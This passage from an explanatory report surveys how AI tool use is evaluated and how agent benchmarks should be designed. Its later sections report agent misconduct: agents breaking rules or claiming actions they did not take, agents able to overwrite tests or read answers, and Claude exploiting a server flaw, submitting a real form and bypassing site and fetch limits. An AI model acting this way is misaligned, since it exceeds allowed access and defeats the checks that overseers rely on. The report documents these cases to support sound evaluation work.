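Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over all of training, ignoring its sign. The tool's share of the total was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so more than 70% of the change came from the models' performance without tools.

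Qwen3-VL's tool gain shrank during training because its score without tools rose faster than its score with them, although it still did better with the tool than without it. The value of 0.22 therefore does not mean that better tool use produced 22% of the model's improvement. For Qwen2.5-VL, the tool gain grew.

Both models also learned to make fewer mistakes when the tool was available, but they improved little at using it on problems they could not otherwise solve. Ma and colleagues looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL missed without tools both before and after training. With the tool available, it still missed 370 of these, including 271 where it never called the tool. The reviewers sampled 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have called the tool in 82.

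The other 99 failures did include a call. In 52, the model cropped the wrong area. In 37, the crop contained enough information but the model answered incorrectly, and in 10 the target remained too hard to make out. Better cropping would therefore address only about half of these failures.

### What happens when the tool returns the wrong picture?

A more direct test is to let the model ask for a crop and then give it something else. Wang, Peng and colleagues ran this test on six open models in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026). The table shows the models' accuracy on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large pictures. A wrong crop is a random part of the same picture.

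| Model | No tools (%) | Real crops (%) | Wrong crops (%) | Blank images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 53.9 |

DeepEyes made about one tool call per question, but it scored just as well with wrong crops or blank images in place of the ones the tool returned, so the content of those images did not affect its score. Thyme's results look similar but are weaker evidence, because it averaged only 0.1 calls per question, which left very few images to replace.

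Mini-o3's score fell by 64.2 points with wrong crops, but real crops had raised it only 5.5 points above its score without tools, so most of the fall must come from harm done by the wrong crops. The model often detected that a crop didn't match its request and tried again. Its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and 84.8% of its runs reached the limit of 12 calls, often without an answer.

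Wang and colleagues repeated the test but made the models answer when they reached the limit. Mini-o3 then scored 36.6%, Qwen3-VL-8B 73.0% and Qwen3-VL-4B 69.6%. All three still scored lower than they had without tools, so the wrong crops must also have misled or distracted them.

The choice of replacement affects what researchers can conclude from a result. Returning the original image is also useful because it shows the model the same image again without adding detail.

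| The tool returns | If the score stays the same | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | The model did not need the closer view. A second look or extra reasoning may still have helped. | The closer view probably helped, by adding detail or removing distractions. |
| A wrong crop | The model did not need the right region, perhaps because it could already answer. | The right region may have helped, or the wrong one may have misled the model. |
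| A blank image | The model did not need the returned picture. The act of making a call may still have helped. | The picture may have helped, or the model may have wasted its budget on retries. |

The no-tool score helps distinguish between the explanations in the last column. If the score with a replacement is lower than the no-tool score, the replacement has harmed performance as well as removed useful evidence.

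Whole-run scores can also hide the effect of individual calls. For three of the models, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the right option to the best wrong one, before and after each call. They then compared a real crop with a random one at the same point in the run:

visual evidence gain = change after the real crop − change after the random crop

DeepEyes's preference for the right answer rose by 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the correct image content contributed only 0.053. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it contributed 0.198 on average, but 64% of the calls came when the model already strongly preferred the right answer, and these added almost nothing. The crop clearly helped in the other calls, which added 0.55 on average.

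### Can a model learn to manage without the returned image?

Swapping images only at test time puts a model under conditions that were absent from its training. Shao and colleagues avoided this by training one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with returned images and another with a short text notice in their place. Both versions still wrote out what to inspect and where it was. Across six benchmarks, the version with returned images averaged 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for the version without them, which was also 29% faster on V*.

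Shao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the text of the tool call, because writing it directs the model to the right place in the image. However, the original model averaged 73.9% on the same six benchmarks when it answered directly, with no tools or extra training. The version with images had no overall advantage from its tools, so matching its score without images is weak evidence that images are unnecessary for a model that does benefit from tools.

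Training can also make models pay more attention to what a tool returns. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced each model's first crop on V* with one that either contained the target or missed it. DeepEyes reported the target as visible in 98.8% of the crops that missed it. Another model, CodeV, reported it as not visible in 87.9% of the crops that contained it.

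Zhao and colleagues suspected that the training questions were too easy. If a model can answer without zooming, it earns the same reward whether or not it looks at the crop. They therefore trained a model on questions that it answered more accurately when given the correct crop, and updated the selection as it improved. They also rewarded it for answering directly when it didn't need the tool. The trained model correctly judged whether the target was present in 94.5% of crops. Its accuracy on V* was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the original model.

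*Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) also suggests that the quality of the returned image can matter. In this work, a model uses an image generator to redraw a scene, for example with an obstacle removed. A check of 120 generated images found that the model answered correctly 87% of the time when the new image was accurate and 43% when it was not. Difficult scenes may be harder both to redraw and to reason about, so this gap could overstate the effect of image accuracy. A second test gives better evidence. Choosing the most accurate of ten images raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 53.3% to 59.0%.

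The six models in the crop-swapping test have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and all of them scored above 80% on V* without tools. Claude Fable 5.1 is outside that size range, and it scored below 80% without tools on Chartography, the chart-reading test where code and an image cropper roughly doubled its score. Outside evaluators can replace the cropped images if they run the cropper themselves, even when the model's weights are closed, but they cannot do so inside a hosted tool. With charts, they would also need to replace any measurements the code returns as numbers, because a model could use those to answer without looking at the crop.

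## Does a right answer show that the tools were used well?

In the crop-swapping test, DeepEyes scored just as well when its cropping tool returned blank images. A tool call may therefore contribute nothing to the right answer that follows it.

A benchmark that marks only the final answer gives full marks to any model that answers 17.6 degrees to the cliff railway question, however it used its tools. The model could have guessed from similar railways, or ignored Python's result and given a figure from memory. It could have searched six more times for a fact it already had, or run a program that printed 17.57 without explaining why it used the sine.

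### Successes that break the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often AI agents commit faults in customer service runs that are scored as successful. They tested three models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, which mainly checks whether the agent reached the correct end state. GPT-5 then judged each run for six kinds of fault, such as breaking a company rule, inventing a price or claiming to have done something it had not. They also used a stricter score, which counts a success only if the run had none of these faults.

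| Model | Retail, usual score (%) | Retail, stricter score (%) | Airline, usual score (%) | Airline, stricter score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one hidden fault. On the retail tasks, Mistral did better than Kimi on the usual score but worse on the stricter one.

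The stricter score penalises a trivial misstatement as much as an unauthorised refund, so it may exaggerate the practical problem. The faults seem to be real, since Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed faults in about 95% of them. That check could not reveal faults that GPT-5 had missed, including in its own runs.

### Better answers, weaker arguments

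In mathematics, a model can use a computed result in place of a mathematical argument. In one competition problem, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash found one set by algebra, then ran a Python search that found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. It concluded that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

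The answer is right, but as with the number bases on the AIME, ruling out larger values takes an argument. If n is the smallest number in the set, the two products add up to at least 2n² + 6n + 2, while the third product is at most n² + 9n + 20. The sum is therefore larger than the third product whenever n is above 6, so a program has to check only six values of n.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) give this example in *From Proof to Program*. They collected 1,679 competition problems where Python should help but not be enough, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without a code interpreter. Megagon Labs, where the three researchers work, says the study was accepted to ACL 2026, a conference on language processing.

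The researchers compared reasoning only on problems with correct final answers. GPT-5 read the two solutions in random order and chose the one with less serious errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and calculation. The table shows results for four of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Accuracy, no tools (%) | Accuracy, Python (%) | Judge preferred no tools (%) | Judge preferred Python (%) |
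|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Average of seven | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 |

The paper's summary reports that tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, while the judge preferred the reasoning of runs without tools up to 41.5% more often. These two figures come from different models. The 19.3 points are o4-mini's gain, and the judge had no clear preference between its solutions with and without tools. The 41.5% comes from GPT-4.1-mini (58.6 / 41.4 = 1.415), which became slightly less accurate with Python. For Claude Opus 4, Python improved both accuracy and the judge's opinion of the reasoning.

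The average effect on reasoning is therefore modest, though two other measures also suggest that reasoning was worse with Python. Solutions left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution with Python, compared with 46.2% without it, although this measure can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route. A model trained to check individual steps also gave the Python solutions lower scores on average. However, it scored GPT-5 far below GPT-4.1-mini, so its scores for strong models may be unreliable.

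The preference for solutions without tools generally grew as the number of Python calls rose. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that more complex code did not explain the decline in reasoning. Harder problems might explain it, since they probably lead to more calls and leave more room for gaps in the argument.

Two of the researchers also read 70 solutions that the automatic measures had marked as most suspect. They found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them, so the fault is real, but the automatic measures often flag solutions that don't have it.

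Some users may not care about this. For someone who wants to know how many seating plans satisfy a set of rules, a program that counts them all works well. The argument matters more if the program covers only some of the cases, or if the user has to defend the result or adapt the method.

Reasoning may be able to improve without a loss of accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints, GPT-5 chose the new solutions over the ordinary Python ones in 52.7% of comparisons. Accuracy, however, fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. After further training on examples of better reasoning, GPT-5 chose the new solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy was 27.6%.

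### Scoring the process automatically

Besides the efficiency score described earlier, TIDE-Bench has two measures of how a model reached its answer. Li and colleagues define them as follows:

- **Consistency** is whether the model's written reasoning supports its final answer.
- **Tool support** is whether the final answer matches something that a tool returned. An exact match counts, as does enough overlap in wording or, in mathematics, an equal number.

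Both can miss serious mistakes. In the railway example, the wrong answer of 16.8 degrees would still be consistent and supported. Conversely, a model that found the two lengths online and did the trigonometry correctly without a tool would have no tool result that matched its answer.

The efficiency score has a different weakness. A right answer after ten calls scores 0.1, whether the calls were wasteful or the question needed ten searches.

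The average leaves out items without calls, so it can also be based on very few items. GPT-5.4 made 0.012 calls per item, or about 36 calls across the 3,000 items in the six factual and mathematical tests. Its efficiency of 0.369 is therefore an average over at most about 36 items.

The same count helps explain why GPT-5.4 did worse with tools. On SimpleQA, HotpotQA and Omni-MATH together, it got 117 fewer answers right with tools than without them. About 36 calls could not have spoiled that many answers, so bad search results cannot be the main cause. The prompt or the calling protocol is a more likely cause.

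### Should the model have called at all?

Whether a call was needed depends on how the model would have done without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore ran each item without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with the model free to choose. They separate what is true from what the model appears to believe:

- A model has a **true need** for help if its score without the tool is too low.
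- It has a **perceived need** if it says it needs help when asked, with no tool mentioned.
- The **true utility** of a call is the score with the compulsory call minus the score without it.
- A model shows **perceived utility** when it chooses to call.

A model can need a search without benefiting from it, because the search may return nothing useful. In one test, models described 500 people, places or other subjects taken from real chat logs. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of them, and requiring it to search clearly improved 154 of those descriptions. It already described the other 150 well, and requiring a search made 48 of those descriptions clearly worse.

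The table shows scores on this test, where 1 is perfect. The last column uses the better of the first two runs for each item.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Items searched when model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
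| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the items, close to the 39% that would have been best in hindsight. But it gained nothing, which suggests that it often searched for the wrong items. The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 probably overstates the problem, because taking the better of two answers raises a score even if the difference between them is luck, and no model could know both outcomes in advance.

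Models may have better information about their own limits than their choices suggest. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal states of the six open models. For most of them, the classifier predicted true need more accurately than the model's own statements did. Utility was much harder to predict because it also depends on what the tool returns.

The experiment covers only one decision per item. A model in a long chain must also decide whether to make a fifth or tenth call, when its context already holds earlier results.

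### How errors build up

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and all ten must succeed:

0.95¹⁰ = 59.9%

Now suppose that the model detects every failure and retries the step once, again with a 95% chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail:

- success per step = 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%
- success over ten steps = 0.9975¹⁰ = 97.5%

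The improvement depends heavily on how often the model notices its failures. If it notices only half of them, the chain succeeds about 77% of the time. A crashed program is easy to notice because it returns an error message, but a page about the wrong railway looks like any other search result.

The steps in a real task are not independent. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how failures can begin in early steps and spread through later ones. If a model misreads the name on a sign, it may carry out every later search and calculation correctly and still give the wrong answer. Retries are not independent either, since a model that has misunderstood the question is likely to misunderstand it again.

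Dependence can also make the simple calculation too pessimistic. Suppose that on half of the tasks every step succeeds, while on the other, harder half each step succeeds 90% of the time. The average is still 95% per step, but the model completes about 67% of the tasks instead of 60%, because all the failures occur in the harder half. Some failed steps also do no harm, like the wasted hotel search in the railway example.

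Recovery is hard to measure by counting actions. *AlphaDiana* found several checks in a row in both correct and incorrect runs from one harness, OpenClaw. The model may be correcting a mistake or repeating a check that keeps failing. To tell which, a reviewer has to read the result of each check and what the model did next.

### How reliable are reviewers?

People often, but not always, agree on whether a run succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students reviewed 931 runs by AI agents on phones, and pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time. In *AlphaDiana*, two people who labelled 17 types of error in 42 runs agreed on 86.8% of the labels.

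Such percentages can overstate how well reviewers agree if most labels are the same. When two researchers on the mathematics study judged whether Python alone could solve each of 40 problems, they agreed on 92.5% of them. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.531.

Agreement also does not show that reviewers find the errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, even though a person could inspect and redirect each run.

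The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

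*From Watching to Steering* (2026) was more encouraging. People answered questions about coding runs more accurately and quickly with its visual display than with ordinary logs. But the study used only ten questions, and anyone asked to locate an error already knows there is one.

Using a model as the reviewer is cheaper, but the result depends on how much the model reads at once. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on runs where people had already marked the errors. The table shows the share of steps flagged by GPT-5.4 that people had also marked.

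| How GPT-5.4 reviewed the runs | General assistant tasks (%) | Software repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 29.2 | 7.0 |
| Inside the researchers' step-by-step framework | 82.3 | 86.0 |

The researchers work for Deepchecks, the company behind the framework, so an independent test would be useful. These percentages also leave out errors that GPT-5.4 missed.

Reviewing steps separately can also miss problems that are visible only across the whole run. In one run, an agent had to find airflow figures in a YouTube video but made them up. The step-by-step review caught the invented figures and a badly formatted call, but missed the agent's poor choice of sources and repeated failed attempts.

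Model reviewers are best at checking visible actions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a model made no errors when checking taps and swipes on a phone, but was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on questions of meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a model found 92.2% of the runs where human reviewers saw a hallucination (invented or unsupported content), but people disagreed with about a fifth of its flags.

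False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 92% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half of all runs are faulty, about 90% of its flags are correct, but if only 5% are faulty, about a third are.

Some checks on model reviewers also give little information about the errors that the models miss. In *Counsel* (2026), people read only runs that a model had flagged, which saved time.

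### What reviewers cannot see

A list of tool calls and results can show that a model repeated a search or contradicted a page. To tell whether the model guessed or deduced something, an evaluator usually needs to see its reasoning as well. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot detect flawed reasoning behind a correct output.

OpenAI's raw reasoning was also hidden from the judge in the mathematics study, so the judge may have penalised o4-mini and GPT-5 for arguments that they worked through but omitted from their answers. Weaker models often used phrases such as "let's verify programmatically" when they took a shortcut, but GPT-5 tended to use the computed result without comment, which makes the shortcut harder to spot.

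Providers sometimes offer a summary of the reasoning instead, but a summary can look more complete than the original. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that reasoning had no major gaps. Raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1 averaged 3.33, while summaries of it averaged 4.54. Summarising the reasoning cannot add work that the model never did. Even the raw text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

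When a model uses hosted tools, the provider may withhold the text of the pages that the model read. A reviewer then cannot tell whether the answer came from a page, contradicted it or ignored it. Marking such answers as unsupported would penalise the model for text that its provider withheld. Leaving them out would limit the review to runs with better records, and those runs may not be typical.

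## How should a benchmark for chained tool use be designed?

An evaluator building a new benchmark can run the tools locally, which records every page the model reads. The evaluator can also choose questions that a model is unlikely to answer without tools. For example, the benchmark could have 500 questions and three tools: web search, an image cropper and a Python interpreter.

### Deciding what to estimate

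Say the evaluator wants to know how much the three tools together raise a model's accuracy. With S again standing for the model's average score, the quantity is:

tool gain = S(M, all three tools, H, B) − S(M, no tools, H, B)

The harness (H) and budget (B) are the same on both sides, so the evaluator has to hold them fixed.

The choice of questions affects how well the measured gain from tools applies to ordinary use. Steunebrink argues in *How to Create a Benchmark* (2026) that tasks should have real business or industrial value and that experts in the field should write or specify them. But few everyday questions need three tools, so a benchmark made up only of questions that do will probably show a larger gain than most users would get.

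### Writing questions that need a chain of calls

The cliff railway question is almost a good template for an item. The crop reveals the railway's name, which makes the search possible, and the search supplies the two lengths. But a current model can probably calculate a single angle from them without Python. A longer calculation would fix this. For example, the local history page could list daily passenger numbers for a year, and the question could ask which 30 consecutive days had the highest total.

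Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMosaic-Bench*, automated this kind of construction. Their benchmark has 621 tasks and 77 tools covering medicine and biology, finance, maps, video and the web. In one task, the model has to identify a clinical trial of a skin bacterium, and one clue is that a study site lies north of Interstate 90 in Chicago. The model therefore needs both trial records and a map. Du and colleagues built the tasks in two stages:

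1. One AI agent planned a question while another called the tools to gather facts for it. The planner then combined the facts into a question with several conditions.
2. An agent with only web search tried to solve the question, and also tried each condition separately. If a condition gave away the answer, another agent rewrote it or merged it with others. This continued until web search failed and no single condition was enough.

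Automatic filters removed tasks that took too few tool calls or whose answers did not follow from the tool results. Human reviewers then corrected or discarded faulty tasks.

GPT-5 solved 38.2% of the tasks with only web search and 38.6% with the specialised tools. Within individual domains, the specialised tools raised its score by 10.0 points on video and 7.4 on maps, but lowered it by 9.7 on medicine and biology.

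In the single-subject tests, the specialised tools replaced web search instead of adding to it, so these differences don't show how much the tools add. GPT-5 may have done worse on medicine because it could no longer search the web. On the 103 tasks that combined subjects, the models had every tool. GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 each solved two fewer of these tasks than with web search alone, which could easily be chance. To measure what a tool adds, an evaluator should leave the other tools in place.

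Another approach is to have people write questions for existing services. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Human experts wrote and checked 1,000 tasks, 98.6% of which need tools from at least two servers. The questions never name a tool, and the model gets an average of 15 tools per task but needs only about four, so it has to work out which ones are relevant.

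The best of the 20 models, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 40.2%. Bandi and colleagues attribute 63.3% of the failures to problems such as stopping too early or combining results wrongly, and the other 36.7% to the tool calls themselves. An older model, o3 Pro, made no tool calls in 40% of its failed runs. A model can therefore score low on this kind of benchmark because it did not try the tools rather than because it used them badly.

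### Does each question need every tool?

A question that looks as if it needs a tool may have a shortcut. The evaluator can check each item in four steps:

1. Run a reference solution, which is a known series of calls that leads to the answer. This shows that the item is solvable.
2. Give a strong model all three tools and several attempts.
3. Take away one tool at a time and repeat the attempts.
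4. Change an early result and check that the answer changes. If a sign with a different railway's name leads to the same answer, the later steps do not depend on the crop.

The third step works only if the remaining tools cannot do the missing tool's job. Removing the cropper changes little if Python can open the image file and crop it. Python can also fetch web pages if its sandbox has an internet connection. The evaluator should therefore keep the image out of the sandbox and disconnect the sandbox from the network. UK AISI documents a setting in Inspect for disconnecting the network.

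A few failures are also weak evidence that a model needs a tool. A model with a 30% chance of solving an item without search would still fail four attempts in a row 24% of the time:

0.7⁴ = 0.24

The result also applies only to the model that ran the check. Du and colleagues kept tasks that their web-only agent could not solve, but GPT-5 solved 237 of the 621 with web search alone.

### How screening can inflate the tool gain

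If an evaluator keeps only the items that a model failed without tools and then tests the same model on them, the measured gain from tools will be too large. Evaluators may be drawn to this filter because the other items seem to provide little information about tool use.

In an extreme case, tools make no difference, and the model has a 60% chance of solving any item with or without them. It fails about 400 of 1,000 candidate items in a single run without tools, and the evaluator keeps those 400. If the evaluator counts that run as the no-tool score, the model scores 0% without tools and about 60% with them. This gain is false because the evaluator selected items the model failed by chance, and a fresh run on them without tools would also score about 60%.

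Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the evaluator has still chosen items that favour tools. Here is a more realistic pool of 1,000 candidates:

| Kind of item | Candidates | Score without tools (%) | Score with tools (%) | Items kept after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools help | 500 | 30 | 70 | 350 |
| Tools get in the way | 500 | 90 | 80 | 50 |

Across all the candidates, the tool gain is 15 points. On the items the evaluator keeps, it is much larger, even with fresh runs:

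(350 × 40 − 50 × 10) / 400 = 33.75 points

The screening has removed most of the items on which tools could do harm. This is why TIDE-Bench may overstate Qwen3-4B's gains.

Screening with a separate model reduces the bias. If that model's failures were unrelated to whether tools helped the tested model, the gain would stay at 15 points. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so some bias will usually remain. A model from another developer may be a better choice than an older version of the tested model.

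The evaluator can also keep a random tenth of the rejected items and count each of them ten times when estimating the gain for the whole pool. This corrects the bias but makes the estimate less precise, because a few items carry so much weight.

Screening for difficulty also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, so experts should check the answers again afterwards.

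### Testing the grader

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had faults in their tasks and seven had faults in their grader, the program or model that marks each response. Some of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them if it leaves the bookings unchanged. An agent that returned nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

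Zhu and colleagues used such cases to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks, marking and reporting. It recommends investigating surprising results in early tests. In one cybersecurity benchmark, agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack, and the cause turned out to be a gap in the network setup. Success rates fell by 10% after the developers closed the gap.

A grader can also accept an answer that skipped the work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a guide to benchmark design in November 2026, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*. In it, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026) encourage developers to start from existing open tasks and tools and put their effort into expertise and checking. Their example comes from a physics laboratory, where an agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a graphene spectrum.

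PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide to building agent evaluations, reports that a simple script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks by reading off the heights of the peaks, without fitting any curves. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide adds a check on each fitted peak.

For the example benchmark, the evaluator could give the grader these test answers before running any model:

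| Test answer | Correct mark |
|---|---|
| The reference answer | Pass |
| The same answer in different words or another date format | Pass |
| An empty answer | Fail |
| A list of every possible answer | Fail |
| The result of an earlier step, such as the railway's name | Fail |

Partial credit needs care because it can let a model pass without finishing the chain. In MCP-Atlas, each task has a list of facts that the answer should contain, and a model passes if it earns at least 75% of the marks. On a task with four facts, it can miss one completely and still pass, even if that fact is the end of the chain.

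The choice of grader can change a model's score by as much as the gap between leading models. Bandi and colleagues had three language models grade every response, and each tested model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the grader. Muse Spark led second-placed Claude Opus 4.7 by 3.1 points. However, the rankings changed little between graders.

Graders can also reject good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the benchmark marked the attempt as a failure.

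Reading some trajectories helps find such cases and shows why a model failed. In the graphene example, gpt-oss-120b failed 13 runs. In 11 it produced no results file, and in the other two it fitted the curves badly.

### Keeping some items private

Bandi and colleagues published a random half of MCP-Atlas and kept the other half private. If a model does much better on the public half, it may have seen those items in training. But this check can miss a modest leak, because for a model that scores about 80%, the difference between its scores on two 500-item halves has a margin of error of about 5 points.

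Keeping items private also makes it harder for others to find mistakes. PyTorchKR reports that the Hugging Face guide suggests developers protect the questions but publish the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the task design.

Private items can still leak during a test. A hosted model's provider receives every question, and a live search engine receives the model's queries. Google DeepMind has tried a "double-blind" evaluation in a secure computing environment, where the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the questions. A local search tool would at least keep the queries away from search companies.

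### Fixing the tools

Using a dated version of a tool fixes its features but not always its results. For newer Claude models, UK AISI's Inspect uses a February 2026 version of Anthropic's search tool, which filters results with code, but evaluators can select the March 2025 version instead. The search index can change under either version, so the same query may return different results later.

Bandi and colleagues fixed the version of each server and restarted it between runs, but the servers still connect to live services. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on websites that change. When they checked OSWorld, a test of computer use, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

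*LiveMCPBench* (2025) started with 5,588 server configurations, excluded servers that need access keys, and ended with 70 servers and 527 tools, packaged together so that others could run the same setup. Excluding servers that need access keys makes the test easier to repeat, but it also leaves out many of the services that businesses use.

Another option is to record a tool's responses and replay them when a model makes the same request. This works well for simple lookups, such as the weather on a given date, but badly for search, because two models rarely word their queries exactly the same way. For the example benchmark, a fixed document collection is better. The evaluator can run the cropper and Python in a container, a self-contained software package, and state their versions in the prompt.

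The evaluator should also avoid adding tools partway through. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* expands the harness while keeping the model the same, and some agents began to fail tasks they had previously solved. The largest loss, 34.7% on the benchmark's measure of retention, came from adding specialist agents rather than tools.

Finally, each run needs a clean environment with no access to the answers. In KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics processors, correct answers stayed in memory where the model's program could read them. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the files used to test its work and score 100% without completing any tasks.

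### The risks of live access

A model with live web access can also affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
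- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool

Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Some of the cases in which Claude bypassed site limits involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

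Even rare actions become likely in a large benchmark. Imagine that a model submits a real form in one of every 10,000 runs with live search. Over 6,000 such runs, the chance of at least one submission is:

1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 45%

With ten models, it is almost certain. A submitted form can also spoil the benchmark, because later runs may find a different page.

The link-shortening cases show that limits inside a tool may not hold. Blocking unapproved addresses at the network level is safer because the restriction applies to every tool. Inspect can also require a person to approve mouse clicks and certain key presses, but nobody could review thousands of runs this way. An evaluator who needs live search to test a product could keep that part of the test small and have people watch it.

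### Budgets and tool failures

Under the same time limit, a model that writes more slowly can be much less likely to finish. PyTorchKR describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which moving OpenAI's models from the Codex harness to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap narrowed when each task had more time, so the audit attributes it mainly to the time limit rather than to ability.

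A limit on tool calls cannot apply to the no-tool condition, so a limit on total tokens suits the example benchmark better, as long as it covers both the model's writing and the tool results. A model without tools can then use all its tokens for reasoning. Evaluators who care about price could set a limit in dollars instead.

Whatever the unit, the limit should leave room for mistakes. The reference solutions in MCP-Atlas average 9.8 steps, so a limit of ten calls would leave almost no room for a wasted search on a typical task. A small pilot can show how many runs reach the limit. If many do, the benchmark partly measures how efficiently a model works.

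Tools sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting interruptions and stopping the evaluation. In WebArena, which uses copies of real websites, limits on how often an agent could visit a site made some tasks impossible. Bandi and colleagues instead leave rate limits and temporary errors in, because real users encounter them too.

A benchmark can use real tool errors or planned ones, depending on its purpose. A test of performance in use should include real errors. In a comparison of models, real errors may affect the models unequally, because one might meet a busy server that another avoids. If the evaluator wants to measure how well models recover from errors, every model should face the same planned error at the same point.

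The evaluator should write the rule for handling unplanned tool failures before seeing any results. A simple rule, applied to every model and condition, is to repeat the whole run up to three times. If the tool still fails, the evaluator can drop the item from every condition and report how many items were dropped. Dropping it from only the failed condition would mean comparing scores on different questions.

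### Which conditions to run

With three tools, there are eight possible combinations, from no tools to all three. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the evaluator might run each item three times in each condition:

500 items × 3 repeats × 8 conditions = 12,000 runs per model

At the $0.46 per question that OpenRouter reported for its most accurate search setup, this would cost about $5,500 per model, although the runs without search should be cheaper. Smaller designs save money but answer fewer questions:

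| Conditions | Runs per model | What the evaluator can no longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 12,000 | |
| No tools, all tools, and all but one of each tool | 7,500 | What one tool adds alone, the interaction between two tools, and Shapley values |
| No tools and all tools | 3,000 | Anything about individual tools |

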